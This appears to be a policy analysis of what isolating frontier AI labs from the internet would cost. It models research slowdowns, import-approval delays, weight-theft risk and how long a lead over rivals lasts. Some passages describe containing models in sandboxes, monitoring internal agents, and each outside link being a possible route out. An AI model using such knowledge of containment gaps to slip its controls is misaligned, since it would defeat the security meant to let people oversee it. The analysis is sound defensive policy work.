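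OpenAI was short of computing power at the same time. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. An outsider could not tell how much of any slowdown in progress that autumn came from isolation and how much from the shortage of computing power.

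OpenAI's own descriptions of the cost also need some caution. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). That shift covers far more than network isolation. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed safety rules for all frontier developers and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis of this proposal, notes that OpenAI said its own pause in training and evaluation had a competitive cost. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has a reason to stress what it gave up because it wants its rivals to accept the same rules.

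### Model quality and later releases

The most important lasting downside would be weaker models. OpenAI did not list this among the costs in August, but that was two months before it announced offline training for all its frontier models. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once on the live web and once on the cache. At frontier scale, this would be very expensive, and the lab would have to put a model back online.

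Smaller experiments suggest the loss need not be large. In the ProMMSearchAgent study, the agent trained without live search was only slightly less accurate and took much less time to train. A lab that trains offline may therefore recover some of the loss by using the time saved for more training. Stored pages also stay the same between runs, which makes it easier to tell whether a change in the training method affected the results. However, frontier models are trained on a much wider range of tasks than the agent in that study was.

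OpenAI kept releasing models. GPT-6 Astra was available by 11 September, about five weeks after OpenAI said it was slowing the model's development. The *Safety* section of OpenAI's announcements lists an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a month after it took its evaluations offline.

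These dates are weak evidence about the effect of offline training. A model released in October was probably trained mostly before the rule took effect, and even the November models may have been partly trained before then. Any harm to quality would be clearest in models whose reinforcement learning was entirely offline, and those may not appear until 2027. The releases are better evidence about the effect of the pauses. OpenAI still had models to sell after a few weeks without frontier training, because it had other models further along in development.

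We can learn even less about training from Anthropic's releases, because the October cut-off applied to evaluations. The releases do suggest that a lab can take its internal tests offline and still get a frontier model ready for release within weeks.

### Agents offline, staff online

OpenAI and Anthropic isolated models during training and evaluation, but their staff stayed connected. An engineer moving a workload to the new environment could still look up an error message, download a package for inspection or call a cloud supplier. The companies did not have to relocate anyone, vet researchers for a secure site or persuade them to give up their phones. The episode is therefore evidence of the burden of cutting off agents, without the restrictions on staff that make up much of the burden of an isolated lab.

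The test is incomplete even for agents. A model in training practises research tasks, but the lab doesn't depend on its answers. The agents that write the lab's code and run its experiments are models that staff already use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats the two groups separately. OpenAI plans to contain models in research in sandboxes, and to test the alignment of models in internal use and monitor them closely. A ban on live internet access during training does not in itself take the web away from an agent that is helping an engineer, whereas an isolated lab would take both groups offline.

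The remaining outside links save OpenAI the expense of replacing outside services, as an isolated lab would have to. But each link is a possible route out, so OpenAI has to pay to guard, test and repair it for as long as it exists. An air gap would remove most of that work, but OpenAI would then have to run everything inside and carry data across by hand.

An isolated lab would probably have higher ongoing costs than OpenAI, since it would need an offline cache, monitoring, continual testing and restrictions on its staff. Its one-off costs could be higher because it would have more to build, or lower if it started early enough to avoid emergency pauses.

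None of this gives a slowdown factor, because the factor depends on how long each research cycle takes after work restarts, not on how long work stopped. OpenAI could estimate how much of the slowdown comes from isolating agents by comparing how long the same kinds of experiment took before July and after 1 October, excluding time researchers spent waiting for alignment evidence or chips.

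## How the cost changes as research speeds up

No lab has published such a comparison, so any estimate of the slowdown factor depends on assumptions. A simple model can still show how restrictions on staff, restrictions on agents and waits for approval combine, and which matters most once agents do most of the work.

### A model of one research cycle

In a connected lab, a research cycle takes *T* days, made up of *H* days of human work and *A* days of agent work. People choose the experiment and judge the result, while agents write the code and analyse the output. The basic model leaves out the time an experiment spends running on the lab's chips.

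Isolation lengthens the cycle in three ways. Human work takes longer by a fraction *p*, because of the restrictions on staff. Agent work takes longer by a fraction *q*, because agents have to manage without some outside inputs. The cycle also gains a fixed delay of *d* days, which it spends waiting for imports and approvals. The isolated lab's cycle therefore takes (1 + *p*)*H* + (1 + *q*)*A* + *d* days, and dividing by *T* gives the slowdown factor:

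*S* = 1 + (*pH* + *qA* + *d*) / *T*

The delay is "fixed" because it doesn't depend on how much work the cycle contains. Checking a dataset takes a reviewer just as long whether an agent designed the experiment in an afternoon or a person designed it in two weeks.

Under the SL5 draft, a cycle may have to wait for imports to be screened, enclave code to be tested and signed, or data to be carried between enclaves on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of carrying data this way, in which reinforcement learning runs across several sites that exchange updates once a day. But an experiment that runs on the outer network and uses only material already inside may need none of these steps. So *d* averages over cycles with long waits and cycles with none.

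### A worked example

Suppose that *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 1. These values and the cycle lengths are assumptions. In the first case, people do most of the work (*H* = 8, *A* = 2). In the second, agents do most of it, and the whole cycle is five times as fast (*H* = 0.4, *A* = 1.6). The last column repeats the second case with a delay of a tenth of a day.

| | Mostly human work | Mostly agent work | Mostly agent work, short delay |
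|---|---|---|---|
| Connected lab's cycle (*T*) | 10 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Extra human time (*pH*) | 3.2 days | 0.16 days | 0.16 days |
| Extra agent time (*qA*) | 0.2 days | 0.16 days | 0.16 days |
| Fixed delay (*d*) | 1 day | 1 day | 0.1 days |
| Days lost per cycle | 4.4 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Isolated lab's cycle | 14.4 days | 3.32 days | 2.42 days |
| Slowdown factor (*S*) | 1.44 | 1.66 | 1.21 |

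Automation cuts the days lost per cycle by 70%, from 4.4 to 1.32, yet the slowdown factor rises from 1.44 to 1.66. Most of the lost time comes from restrictions on staff when people do the research. Those restrictions hardly matter once agents do it, and the one-day delay then accounts for three quarters of the loss. The slowdown factor rises because the delay is still one day, while the cycle has shrunk from ten days to two.

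### Absolute and relative cost

In this example, whether automation reduces the burden of isolation depends on the lab's goal. Suppose the lab has a research programme of 100 experiments, each building on the last. With mostly human work, a connected lab would finish in 1,000 days and an isolated one in 1,440, a delay of 440 days. With mostly agent work, they would finish in 200 and 332 days, a delay of 132 days. A lab that wants to complete a particular programme by a particular date should therefore find isolation easier to accept after automation.

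The isolated lab's disadvantage looks larger over a fixed period. In a year of mostly human work, the connected lab completes about 37 experiment cycles and the isolated lab 25. With agents, they complete about 183 and 110, so the isolated lab falls behind by 73 cycles a year instead of 11. This gap is the measure that matters in a race with connected rivals.

Automation still shortens the isolated lab's cycle from 14.4 days to 3.32, a speed-up of about 4.3 times, compared with 5 times for the connected lab.

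As waiting takes up a larger share of each research cycle, security may also weaken, because people will be more tempted to get round the rules. Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, warn of "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers bypass security measures to make their work easier, for example by copying data to their own devices. Their designs are for academic research, where users have a lot of independence. Staff at an isolated lab would have less, but they would have more reason to look for a shortcut if they lost a third of every cycle to waiting than if they lost a fifteenth.

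### How short the delay has to be

The formula is easier to interpret with the fixed delay separated from the rest:

*S* − 1 = (*pH* + *qA*)/*T* + *d*/*T*

The first term is an average of *p* and *q*, weighted by the shares of the work that people and agents do. In the example, it falls from 0.34 to 0.16 because isolation slows agents less than it slows people, while the second term rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Automation lowers the slowdown factor only if the first term falls by more than the second rises.

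To keep the factor at 1.44 after automation, the lab needs (0.32 + *d*)/2 = 0.44, so *d* = 0.56 days, or about 13 hours. If the average delay is below that, automation reduces the burden of isolation in relative as well as absolute terms. The delay has to shrink by only 44%, while the cycle shrinks by 80%. If the delay also shrank by 80%, to 0.2 days, the factor would be 1.26.

A lab whose delay is already short may not need to shorten it. If the delay is the same before and after automation, the two factors are equal at *d* = 0.45, and automation reduces the slowdown when *d* is lower.

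This allowance runs out because the lab can automate each piece of human work only once. If the cycle shrinks again, to half a day, while people still do a fifth of the work, the first term stays at 0.16. To keep the factor at 1.44, the average delay would then have to shrink in proportion to the cycle, to 0.14 days, or less than three and a half hours. A one-day delay would give a factor of 3.16.

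### Changing the assumptions

The value of *q* makes little difference to this result while the delay is a full day. If isolation did not slow the agents at all, the factor would still rise from 1.42 to 1.58. Suppose an isolated lab spent an extra 20% on monitoring, the overhead that OpenAI reports, and its rival spent nothing. If this were the only burden on the agents, *q* would be 0.2 and the factor would rise from 1.46 to 1.74. The real difference in monitoring is probably much smaller.

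Once the delay is short, *q* matters more. With *d* = 0.1, the factor for mostly agent work is 1.13 + 0.8*q*, which is below 1.44 if *q* is below about 0.39. The tests of agents with and without web search suggest that *q* is well below that, but nobody has tested agents that also lose their downloads.

A larger *p* makes automation look better, because isolation then slows the human-run lab more. If isolation lengthened human work by 80% instead of 40%, the factor would be 1.76 with mostly human work and 1.74 with mostly agent work, so automation would help slightly even with a one-day delay. But if the few people left inside had a backlog of results to check, *p* could rise as *H* fell, and some of the benefit would disappear.

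The time experiments spend running on chips can reverse the result. An air gap does not slow a training job on a cluster inside it, so this time adds equally to both labs' cycles. If every experiment ran for three days, the connected lab's cycle would take 13 days before automation and 5 days after it. The isolated lab would still lose 4.4 days per cycle before automation and 1.32 days after it, so the slowdown factor would fall from 1.34 to 1.26. With the other values unchanged, automation reduces the slowdown whenever experiments run for more than about 1.4 days.

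That assumes the experiments stay the same length. Agents that can design and analyse an experiment in hours may run many small ones instead. If the running time fell from three days to half a day, the factor would rise from 1.34 to 1.53. Fixed delays therefore slow quick exploratory work the most and barely affect a training run that lasts for weeks.

### Batching requests and importing ahead

A lab can also reduce *d* without speeding up its approvals, by requiring them for fewer cycles. If an approval takes *r* days and a fraction *f* of cycles need one, the average delay per cycle is *d* = *f* × *r*. With a one-day approval, the lab reaches the break-even point of 0.56 if 56% of its cycles need approval. If only one cycle in ten needs it, *d* is 0.1 and the factor is 1.21.

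An agent can reduce *f* by combining several requests. If it asks for everything it needs for the next five cycles at once, and the approval still takes a day, the average delay is 0.2 days per cycle. However, the agent has to predict what it will need over the next ten days, before it has seen the results its next steps depend on. Larger requests may also take longer to review.

Some secure research environments approve planned changes in advance. Under Arenas and colleagues' scheme, adding a dataset or changing the purpose of the analysis normally means classifying the work again, and everyone responsible for the classification has to agree. But a team can list datasets it expects to add later, and may then be able to add them without repeating the process. Arenas and colleagues still recommend repeating it, in case the organisation that supplied the data has changed its mind. A rule like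 this would suit agents that plan several experiments at a time. Without it, agents that change their plans every two days would need new approvals far more often than people who change theirs every two weeks.

The other approach is to import material before anyone asks for it. OpenAI uses its offline cache to do this for training. For software, Arenas and colleagues recommend keeping a mirror, an internal copy of a public package collection, so that researchers can install packages without requesting them.

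They suggest updating the mirror after a short delay, which gives others time to discover malicious code in a new release. They also warn against making the delay too long, because security fixes would arrive late and researchers like to use new packages early. Most research cycles would not have to wait for the update, since agents could use the previous version. But as research speeds up, the same delay would leave the mirror more cycles behind. A one-week delay is less than one cycle for the human-run lab in the example and three and a half cycles for the agent-run lab.

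An isolated lab might not be able to mirror every software package. Arenas and colleagues recommend a full mirror only for moderately sensitive work. At the next level up, they would copy only packages on an approved list, chosen by criteria such as the number of developers and users, whether the source code is available, and how often the package is updated. Even at that level, they do not assume attacks by states, which SL5 is supposed to stop. If a lab kept a similar list, its agents would have to wait for unusual packages.

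Agents can also work on another project while they wait. In the agent-run example, each isolated cycle contains 2.32 days of work and one day of waiting. A team that alternated between two unrelated projects could work on one while waiting on the other. It would finish a cycle every 2.32 days, compared with every two days for a connected team, so its total output would fall by a factor of only 1.16. This doesn't help with a single urgent project in which each experiment depends on the last, which would still take 1.66 times as long.

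### Approval times in existing secure environments

The best public figures for *r* come from trusted research environments, closed computer systems in which researchers analyse sensitive data such as medical records. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, an interview study of 19 of them, found that 12 let researchers import both data and code. A gatekeeper has to approve each import, typically after manually checking it for hidden data and dangerous code. Human review therefore accounts for most of the wait.

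Three British environments publish how long this takes. UK LLC's *Moving files in and out* gives an average of one day in 2024, which is the value of *d* in the example. HIC, the University of Dundee's health data service, has quoted one to three days for simple files such as tables and reports. Genomics England's *airlock process* allows up to seven working days, and some requests need approval from at least two committee members. The table puts these times into the model as if every cycle needed one import and working days were ordinary days.

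| Environment | Approval time | *S*, mostly human work | *S*, mostly agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | 1 day on average | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| HIC | 1 to 3 days | 1.44 to 1.64 | 1.66 to 2.66 |
| Genomics England | Up to 7 working days | Up to 2.04 | Up to 4.66 |

These figures may be too low for an AI lab. HIC classes requests that involve AI and machine learning as more complex than the simple files in its estimate. UK LLC's average covers files, but requests for new data go to a separate team that considers them case by case. HIC also assesses requests only on weekdays, which matters more to agents than to people. An agent that asked for a file on Friday evening would wait at least two and a half days.

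However, these organisations have little reason to pay for faster reviews because, unlike a frontier lab, they don't have to keep thousands of agents busy. If import reviewers worked to the 30-minute deadline that OpenAI sets for judging serious security alerts, *d* would be about 0.02 days even with an approval in every cycle, and the factor for mostly agent work would be 1.17. Checking an unfamiliar package properly may take longer than judging an alert, but an isolated lab needs people on site at night anyway, and some of them could review imports.

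For classified computing, which is closer to what SL5 demands, there are descriptions of data transfers but no figures for how long they take. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, reports that the US Defense Information Systems Agency gained approval for a controlled link between its unclassified and classified software development systems. Before that, moving data between the two often meant burning it onto CDs by hand. The link should shorten the transfer itself, but it does not remove the need to decide what may cross. It also wouldn't meet the SL5 draft's requirement for an air gap.

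### The least certain values

No lab has measured *p*, and the value of 0.4 is little more than a guess. The choice of *p* matters less as agents do more of the work. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 increases the factor from 1.12 to 1.76 when humans do most of the work, but only from 1.58 to 1.74 when agents do. Tests of web search provide some evidence on *q*, but not for whole research projects.

For an agent-run lab, the most important unknown is *f*, the share of cycles that have to wait for an approval. With a one-day wait, raising *f* from 10% to 100% increases the factor from 1.21 to 1.66. The trusted research environments show how long approvals take, but not how often an AI research agent would need one. A connected lab could estimate *f* without isolating anything by counting how many of its agents' experiments use a file that an offline cache would not have contained.

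## Whether an isolated lab would fall behind connected rivals

If two labs would otherwise progress equally fast, the one with a slowdown factor of *S* makes 1/*S* months of progress each month and loses 1 − 1/*S* months of lead. A lead of *L* months therefore lasts *L* / (1 − 1/*S*) months. The table shows how long a lead lasts for the factors from the worked example: 1.21 for agent-run research with short delays, 1.44 for research done mostly by people, and 1.66 for agent-run research with a one-day delay in every cycle.

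Dean assumes the United States leads China by about six months. American labs are probably closer to each other, so the last column uses 49 days, the median time between a leading lab's frontier releases in 2026. That figure comes from a tracker cited in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

| Slowdown factor | Lead lost per month | A six-month lead lasts | A 49-day lead lasts |
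|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 0.17 months | 35 months | 9 months |
| 1.44 | 0.31 months | 20 months | 5 months |
| 1.66 | 0.40 months | 15 months | 4 months |

A lab with a six-month lead could stay isolated for more than a year at any of these factors and still be ahead, but a lab one release ahead would lose its lead within a year.

These figures assume that all progress comes from research. Labs also progress by using more chips, which an air gap doesn't prevent. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that Dean's forecast supplements, attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. With that split, the isolated lab loses its lead half as fast, so a six-month lead at a factor of 1.44 lasts 39 months instead of 20.

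This relief mostly disappears as AI agents take over research. By June 2027 in the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, while computing power grows at its usual rate. Algorithms then account for ten elevenths of all progress, and isolation again sets a lab back by nearly the full amount.

### When progress speeds up later research

Better models do better research, so a lab that falls behind may also make its next advances more slowly. Suppose that each year's worth of progress at today's pace raises research speed by an amount equal to today's speed. Two labs start level, but isolation slows one lab's research by a factor of 1.44. After two years, the connected lab has made about 77 months' worth of progress and the isolated lab about 36. If progress didn't speed up research, the figures would be 24 and 17, and the gap would be less than a fifth as large.

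The gap in time, though, is the same with or without feedback. In both cases, the connected lab passed the isolated lab's current level 7.3 months ago. So the times in the table still hold, provided that each lab's speed depends on its own progress in the same way and *S* stays constant. (Fixed delays would make *S* rise as research cycles got shorter.) But feedback changes how much progress each month of the gap represents. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese project is only two months behind the leading American company in August 2027, but its models speed up algorithmic research 10-fold, while the American company's models speed it up 25-fold.

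A short delay could matter a lot if the first lab to reach some level of automation gained a lasting advantage. That level might be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which uses the term, estimates that AI is progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

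If a leading lab would reach a milestone in *M* months while connected, a connected rival *L* months behind would need *M* + *L* months. If isolation multiplies the leader's time by *S*, the leader needs *S* × *M* months and still arrives first if *S* is less than 1 + *L*/*M*. For a lab that isolated itself in December 2026 with a six-month lead, the limit on *S* would be about 1.86 if *M* was seven months and 1.43 if it was fourteen. A leader can tolerate a larger slowdown when the milestone is close because the delay has less time to build up.

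It is disputed whether a lead in AI can become decisive. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), argues that automated research creates a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead are best able to get further ahead. Sytsma (2026) tested a similar idea in a RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, using a mathematical model of two rival economies. Early leads faded in about 20% of simulations and kept growing in the rest. Among the simulations where the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, 96% involved AI that improved itself.

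The 20% figure depends heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. The parameter for technological feedback could take any value between −0.30 and 0.50 with equal probability, and any value above zero makes a technological lead reinforce itself, so about five in eight simulations started with that advantage built in. The model also describes whole economies rather than labs. It gives better evidence about how hard recovery is. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, even strong measures by the follower prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of the self-improving cases. If labs behave similarly, an isolated lab can't count on catching up by reconnecting later.

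### When computing power is the limit

A research workforce that grows without limit still has to share a limited number of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this would stop AI from rapidly improving its own software. It uses a standard economic formula in which the speed of progress is (½*K*^ρ + ½*N*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *K* is computing power, *N* is research labour, and ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, adding labour can only raise the speed up to a ceiling, while at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. With computing power fixed at today's level, the ceiling is about 6 times today's speed at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

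Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible and that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. For example, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, whereas designing a better washing machine doesn't give a factory more manufacturing equipment. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and their number is fixed. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. It puts the chance of an extremely fast software-driven acceleration at 10–40%.

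The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much isolation would slow a lab. Suppose isolation divides a lab's effective research labour by 1.44 but leaves its chips fully usable. At today's balance of labour and chips, progress slows by a factor of about 1.2 whether ρ is 0, −0.2 or −0.4. If agents then increase labour a hundredfold, the factor stays at 1.2 when ρ is 0 but falls to 1.11 at −0.2 and 1.05 at −0.4. It falls because the lab then has far more research labour than its chips can serve, so it loses little when some of that labour has to wait. If the factor is 1.05, an isolated lab that starts six months ahead of its rivals keeps its lead for about ten years.

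As computing power becomes the limit on research, an isolated lab would suffer more from restrictions that waste chips than from slow import approvals. An approval that takes a day does little harm if other experiments can use the chips in the meantime. Extra monitoring takes computing power away from research directly, and so would a rule that stopped the lab from training one model across several sites.

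*AI 2027* forecasts that the limit will matter well before progress stops. In its scenario for September 2027, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human thinking speed, yet algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts also account for the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This delay also narrows the difference between an isolated lab and a connected one, because training takes equally long in both.

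### What a connected rival learns from outside

Besides affecting research speed, isolation limits what a lab can learn from outsiders. A connected lab's staff can visit a university, ask an outside expert about a strange result or hire someone from a competitor at short notice. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's researchers go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. These contacts are terrible for secrecy, but they also bring in ideas, so isolating a lab would reduce both its leaks and what it learns from others.

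How much an isolated lab would miss depends on whether the useful ideas are published. Published papers can be brought across the air gap a few weeks late, and in OWE-Bench the agents with web search did barely better than those without it. Unpublished ideas from rival labs are probably worth more, and an offline cache will never contain them. A leading lab has less to learn from its rivals than a lab in second or third place does, so it should lose less by being isolated.

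Connected labs also get data from their customers, but an isolated lab that keeps selling older models can import much of the same data. It can also buy data from human experts and bring it in on drives. The scenario's leading company pays billions of dollars for recordings of people doing long tasks, and such recordings would be just as useful to an isolated lab.

The newest training methods may depend less on such data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that the real leaps in capability come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can check, and that examples written by people or other models mostly prepare a model for that stage. A lab can generate many of these tasks and check the results behind an air gap.

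Learning from customers also plays a small role in Sytsma's simulations. Of 2,024 cases that reached a 100-fold income gap, only two arose purely because wider use of AI improved the technology, which in turn attracted more use. Another 80 arose because the leader spent its higher income on hardware. If something similar holds for labs, customers help a lab more by funding its chips than by supplying data.

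### Revenue and the value of internal research

Thiergart and colleagues argue that the value of frontier models is shifting from serving customers to internal research. If so, a lab could give up some sales for security without losing much. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies may even reduce outside access to their best models to stay ahead.

Revenue in 2026 doesn't suggest that customers are becoming unimportant. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow soon, but its central estimate of the current rate is still 5- to 7-fold a year. Leading labs have also been releasing models more often. They would have less reason to put a model on sale every seven weeks if they valued their models mainly for internal research.

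This doesn't refute the claim, because revenue measures only what customers pay, and nobody has estimated the value of the models' internal work. That value could be growing even faster than revenue. Thiergart and colleagues are also describing a lab close to full automation, a stage no lab had reached in 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, doubted in 2025 that the change would come soon. In a text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, it argued that commercial success might take priority over the race to general AI, since OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue than transformative AI.

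For now, sales also help pay for the chips that internal research needs. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing. A lab that gave up most of its customers would need investors or a government to cover a bill of that size, while its connected rivals could use their revenue to buy more chips. If computing power limits research, having fewer chips would hurt the isolated lab more than slow approvals would.

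### Selling older models while isolating new ones

An isolated lab can keep its customers by selling older or smaller models from ordinary datacentres while its newest models stay behind the air gap. RAND's top security level allows this. The leading company in the scenario *AI 2027* does something similar in July 2027, when it keeps its best model for research and sells a smaller version at a tenth of the price. Customers are enthusiastic about the smaller model.

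The cost depends on how long the lab holds each model back. If better models multiply a lab's revenue by ten each year, a lab that sells every model 49 days late earns about 27% less at any given time than it would without the delay. With sixfold annual growth, the loss is about 21%. These estimates are probably too high, because revenue also grows for reasons other than model quality, such as the number of chips a lab sets aside for customers. But they could be too low if a rival released a better model during those 49 days and customers switched.

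An isolated lab also has to divide its chips between two networks. A connected lab can use spare capacity for research at night, when customer demand is low, but an isolated lab can't easily move chips from a public service into a Weight Enclave overnight. It would need more chips for the same work or leave some idle.

Selling a model also lets rivals train on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, compares it to working out a restaurant's recipe by ordering the same dish hundreds of times. Rivals get a model close to the original while doing less of the research. Keeping the next model behind an air gap would not stop them from distilling the one already on sale.

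A lab could check its customers more strictly, but this could make its products harder to access. Toner (2026), speaking about misuse in general, told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance prevention against easy access. A longer delay before release would keep followers further behind but cost the lab more revenue.

Isolating only unreleased models still protects the ones that matter most to a race. A lab that did this could keep most of its sales, and anyone who stole its public model could gain only what customers already had. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for improving security now, starting with internal models, because frontier systems are getting better at hacking so quickly.

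### What theft would cost a connected lab

A connected lab keeps its research speed, but a single theft of its latest weights could end its lead. If the chance of such a theft is a constant *r* each month, the average wait for one is 1/*r* months. At 5% a month, that is 20 months, about as long as a six-month lead lasts in a lab that isolation has slowed by a factor of 1.44. The monthly chance at which the two times are equal is 2.9% for a factor of 1.21 and 6.6% for a factor of 1.66. If the real chance is higher, theft will on average end the lead sooner than isolation would.

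This comparison favors isolation in some ways. It assumes that an air gap prevents every theft and that a single theft wipes out the whole lead. It also ignores that an isolated lab's lead starts shrinking at once, while a connected lab keeps its full lead until the theft. Over 20 months, the isolated lab's lead averages three months rather than six. A lab that cared about the total benefit from being ahead would prefer isolation at a factor of 1.44 only if the monthly chance of theft were at least about 10%, rather than 5%.

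Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. Spies will probably try harder as models become more valuable, so the chance of theft should rise over time. The calculation also leaves out repeated thefts and the continual loss of algorithmic secrets. The average time until a theft can mislead too, because with a constant monthly chance, the first theft comes sooner than that about 63% of the time.

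Nobody knows the real value of *r*. Dean reports that a workshop poll of security professionals found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. If that meant a 90% chance between April 2025 and the end of 2029, the monthly chance would be about 4%. A 50% chance would mean 1.2% a month. The chance for any particular lab is lower, because the poll asked about any frontier model in the country. Even 4% would justify isolation only on the simpler comparison and at the lowest of the three factors, so the risk of theft alone may not justify isolating a lab with average delays.

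### What a thief could do with the weights

*AI 2027* describes such a theft, set in February 2027. Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy the leading company's newest model from about 25 servers. They take roughly 4% of the three-terabyte file from each server and finish in less than two hours. China had been about six months behind the previous summer.

By August, the Chinese project has trained the stolen model further and started using it, but it is two months behind again. It is progressing at half the American company's pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power. The theft therefore removes most of the American lead, but only temporarily.

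Half the pace corresponds to a slowdown factor of 2. An isolated American lab with a factor of 1.44 would still make 0.69 months of progress for every 0.5 that this rival made, so its lead would grow even if isolation did not improve its security. The rival would catch up only if the lab's factor were above 2. Against a connected American company with as many chips, the same isolated lab would lose 0.31 months of ground every month. Whether a lab should worry about falling behind therefore depends on the rival. Isolation looks like a small sacrifice against a country with a well-equipped spy service but a poorly equipped AI industry, and a large one against an American competitor that has no plans to steal anything.

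The scenario is fictional, but the difference in computing power is real. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Neither is China's largest AI company, though, and a government could give one lab the chips of many other companies, as China does in the scenario. The AI Futures Project said in 2026 that it had seen no sign of this happening.

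### How quickly followers catch up without stealing weights

Theft can erase a lead only if followers would not have closed it by other means. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the current gap at 7 to 8 months.

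Models with publicly available weights seem closer to the frontier. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind the best closed models at four months since January 2026, on an index combining many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the gap may have widened slightly. In hacking, where a lead matters most for security, open models were still six to seven months behind in October 2026.

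Public tests may make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The AI Futures Project doubts the four-month figure for another reason. If it were right, there should already have been a Chinese model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and there didn't seem to be one.

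Followers can still come close on individual tests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with public weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A company chooses which tests to publish, so the true gap was probably larger.

Distillation explains some of this speed, but how much is unclear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude linked to Moonshot and over 13 million linked to MiniMax. According to the post, DeepSeek's much smaller effort probably had a negligible effect on its models. Beren sees distillation mainly as a substitute for human experts, who are expensive and slow to manage, and thinks Chinese companies could hire such experts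 at home if they had to. On this view, cutting off access would make it more expensive for Chinese companies to follow the frontier but would not stop them.

If followers stay four to eight months behind by using public information, models that labs sell and their own research, an air gap can't preserve a two-year lead. It can prevent a lead of several months from suddenly dropping to zero. It might also widen the lead if followers depend on secrets leaked from labs, but nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from leaks.

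### If all the leading labs isolate

A lab that isolates alone gives its connected rivals an advantage. If every leading lab also isolated and slowed by the same factor, none would gain on the others. The race would be slower, and each lab's lead would last as long as it would without air gaps.

Labs outside the arrangement would still catch up. If all American labs were slowed by a factor of 1.44 and Chinese labs kept their current speed, a seven-month American lead would last about 23 months. With a factor of 1.21, it would last about 40 months. Both figures assume that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leaders' speed. But slower releases and fewer leaks would give followers less to copy, so they would probably slow down too.

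The isolated labs' factors would also have to be similar. A lab with a factor of 1.21 progresses 19% faster than one with 1.44, so each lab would want to approve imports more quickly than its competitors, and some might do it by checking less. An agreement would therefore have to cover how labs screen software, vet staff and monitor agents, as well as the air gap. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that each lab followed these rules.

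The labs could save money by doing some of the work together. For example, they could share a screened collection of software packages and papers, so that each package needed one thorough check instead of five. They already cooperate on a narrower problem. According to Fudan University, which cites a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. But that cooperation barely slows them down. They would have to give up much more under an agreement to isolate, and the lab in second place would have the strongest reason to refuse.

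### If a government requires it

A government can solve that problem by imposing the same rules on everyone. The American government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements for frontier models, including the testing order of 2 June 2026 that R&D World describes, but it can also compel a lab. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites the export controls the government imposed on Anthropic's models that month as evidence of the control it could exert over any AI lab.

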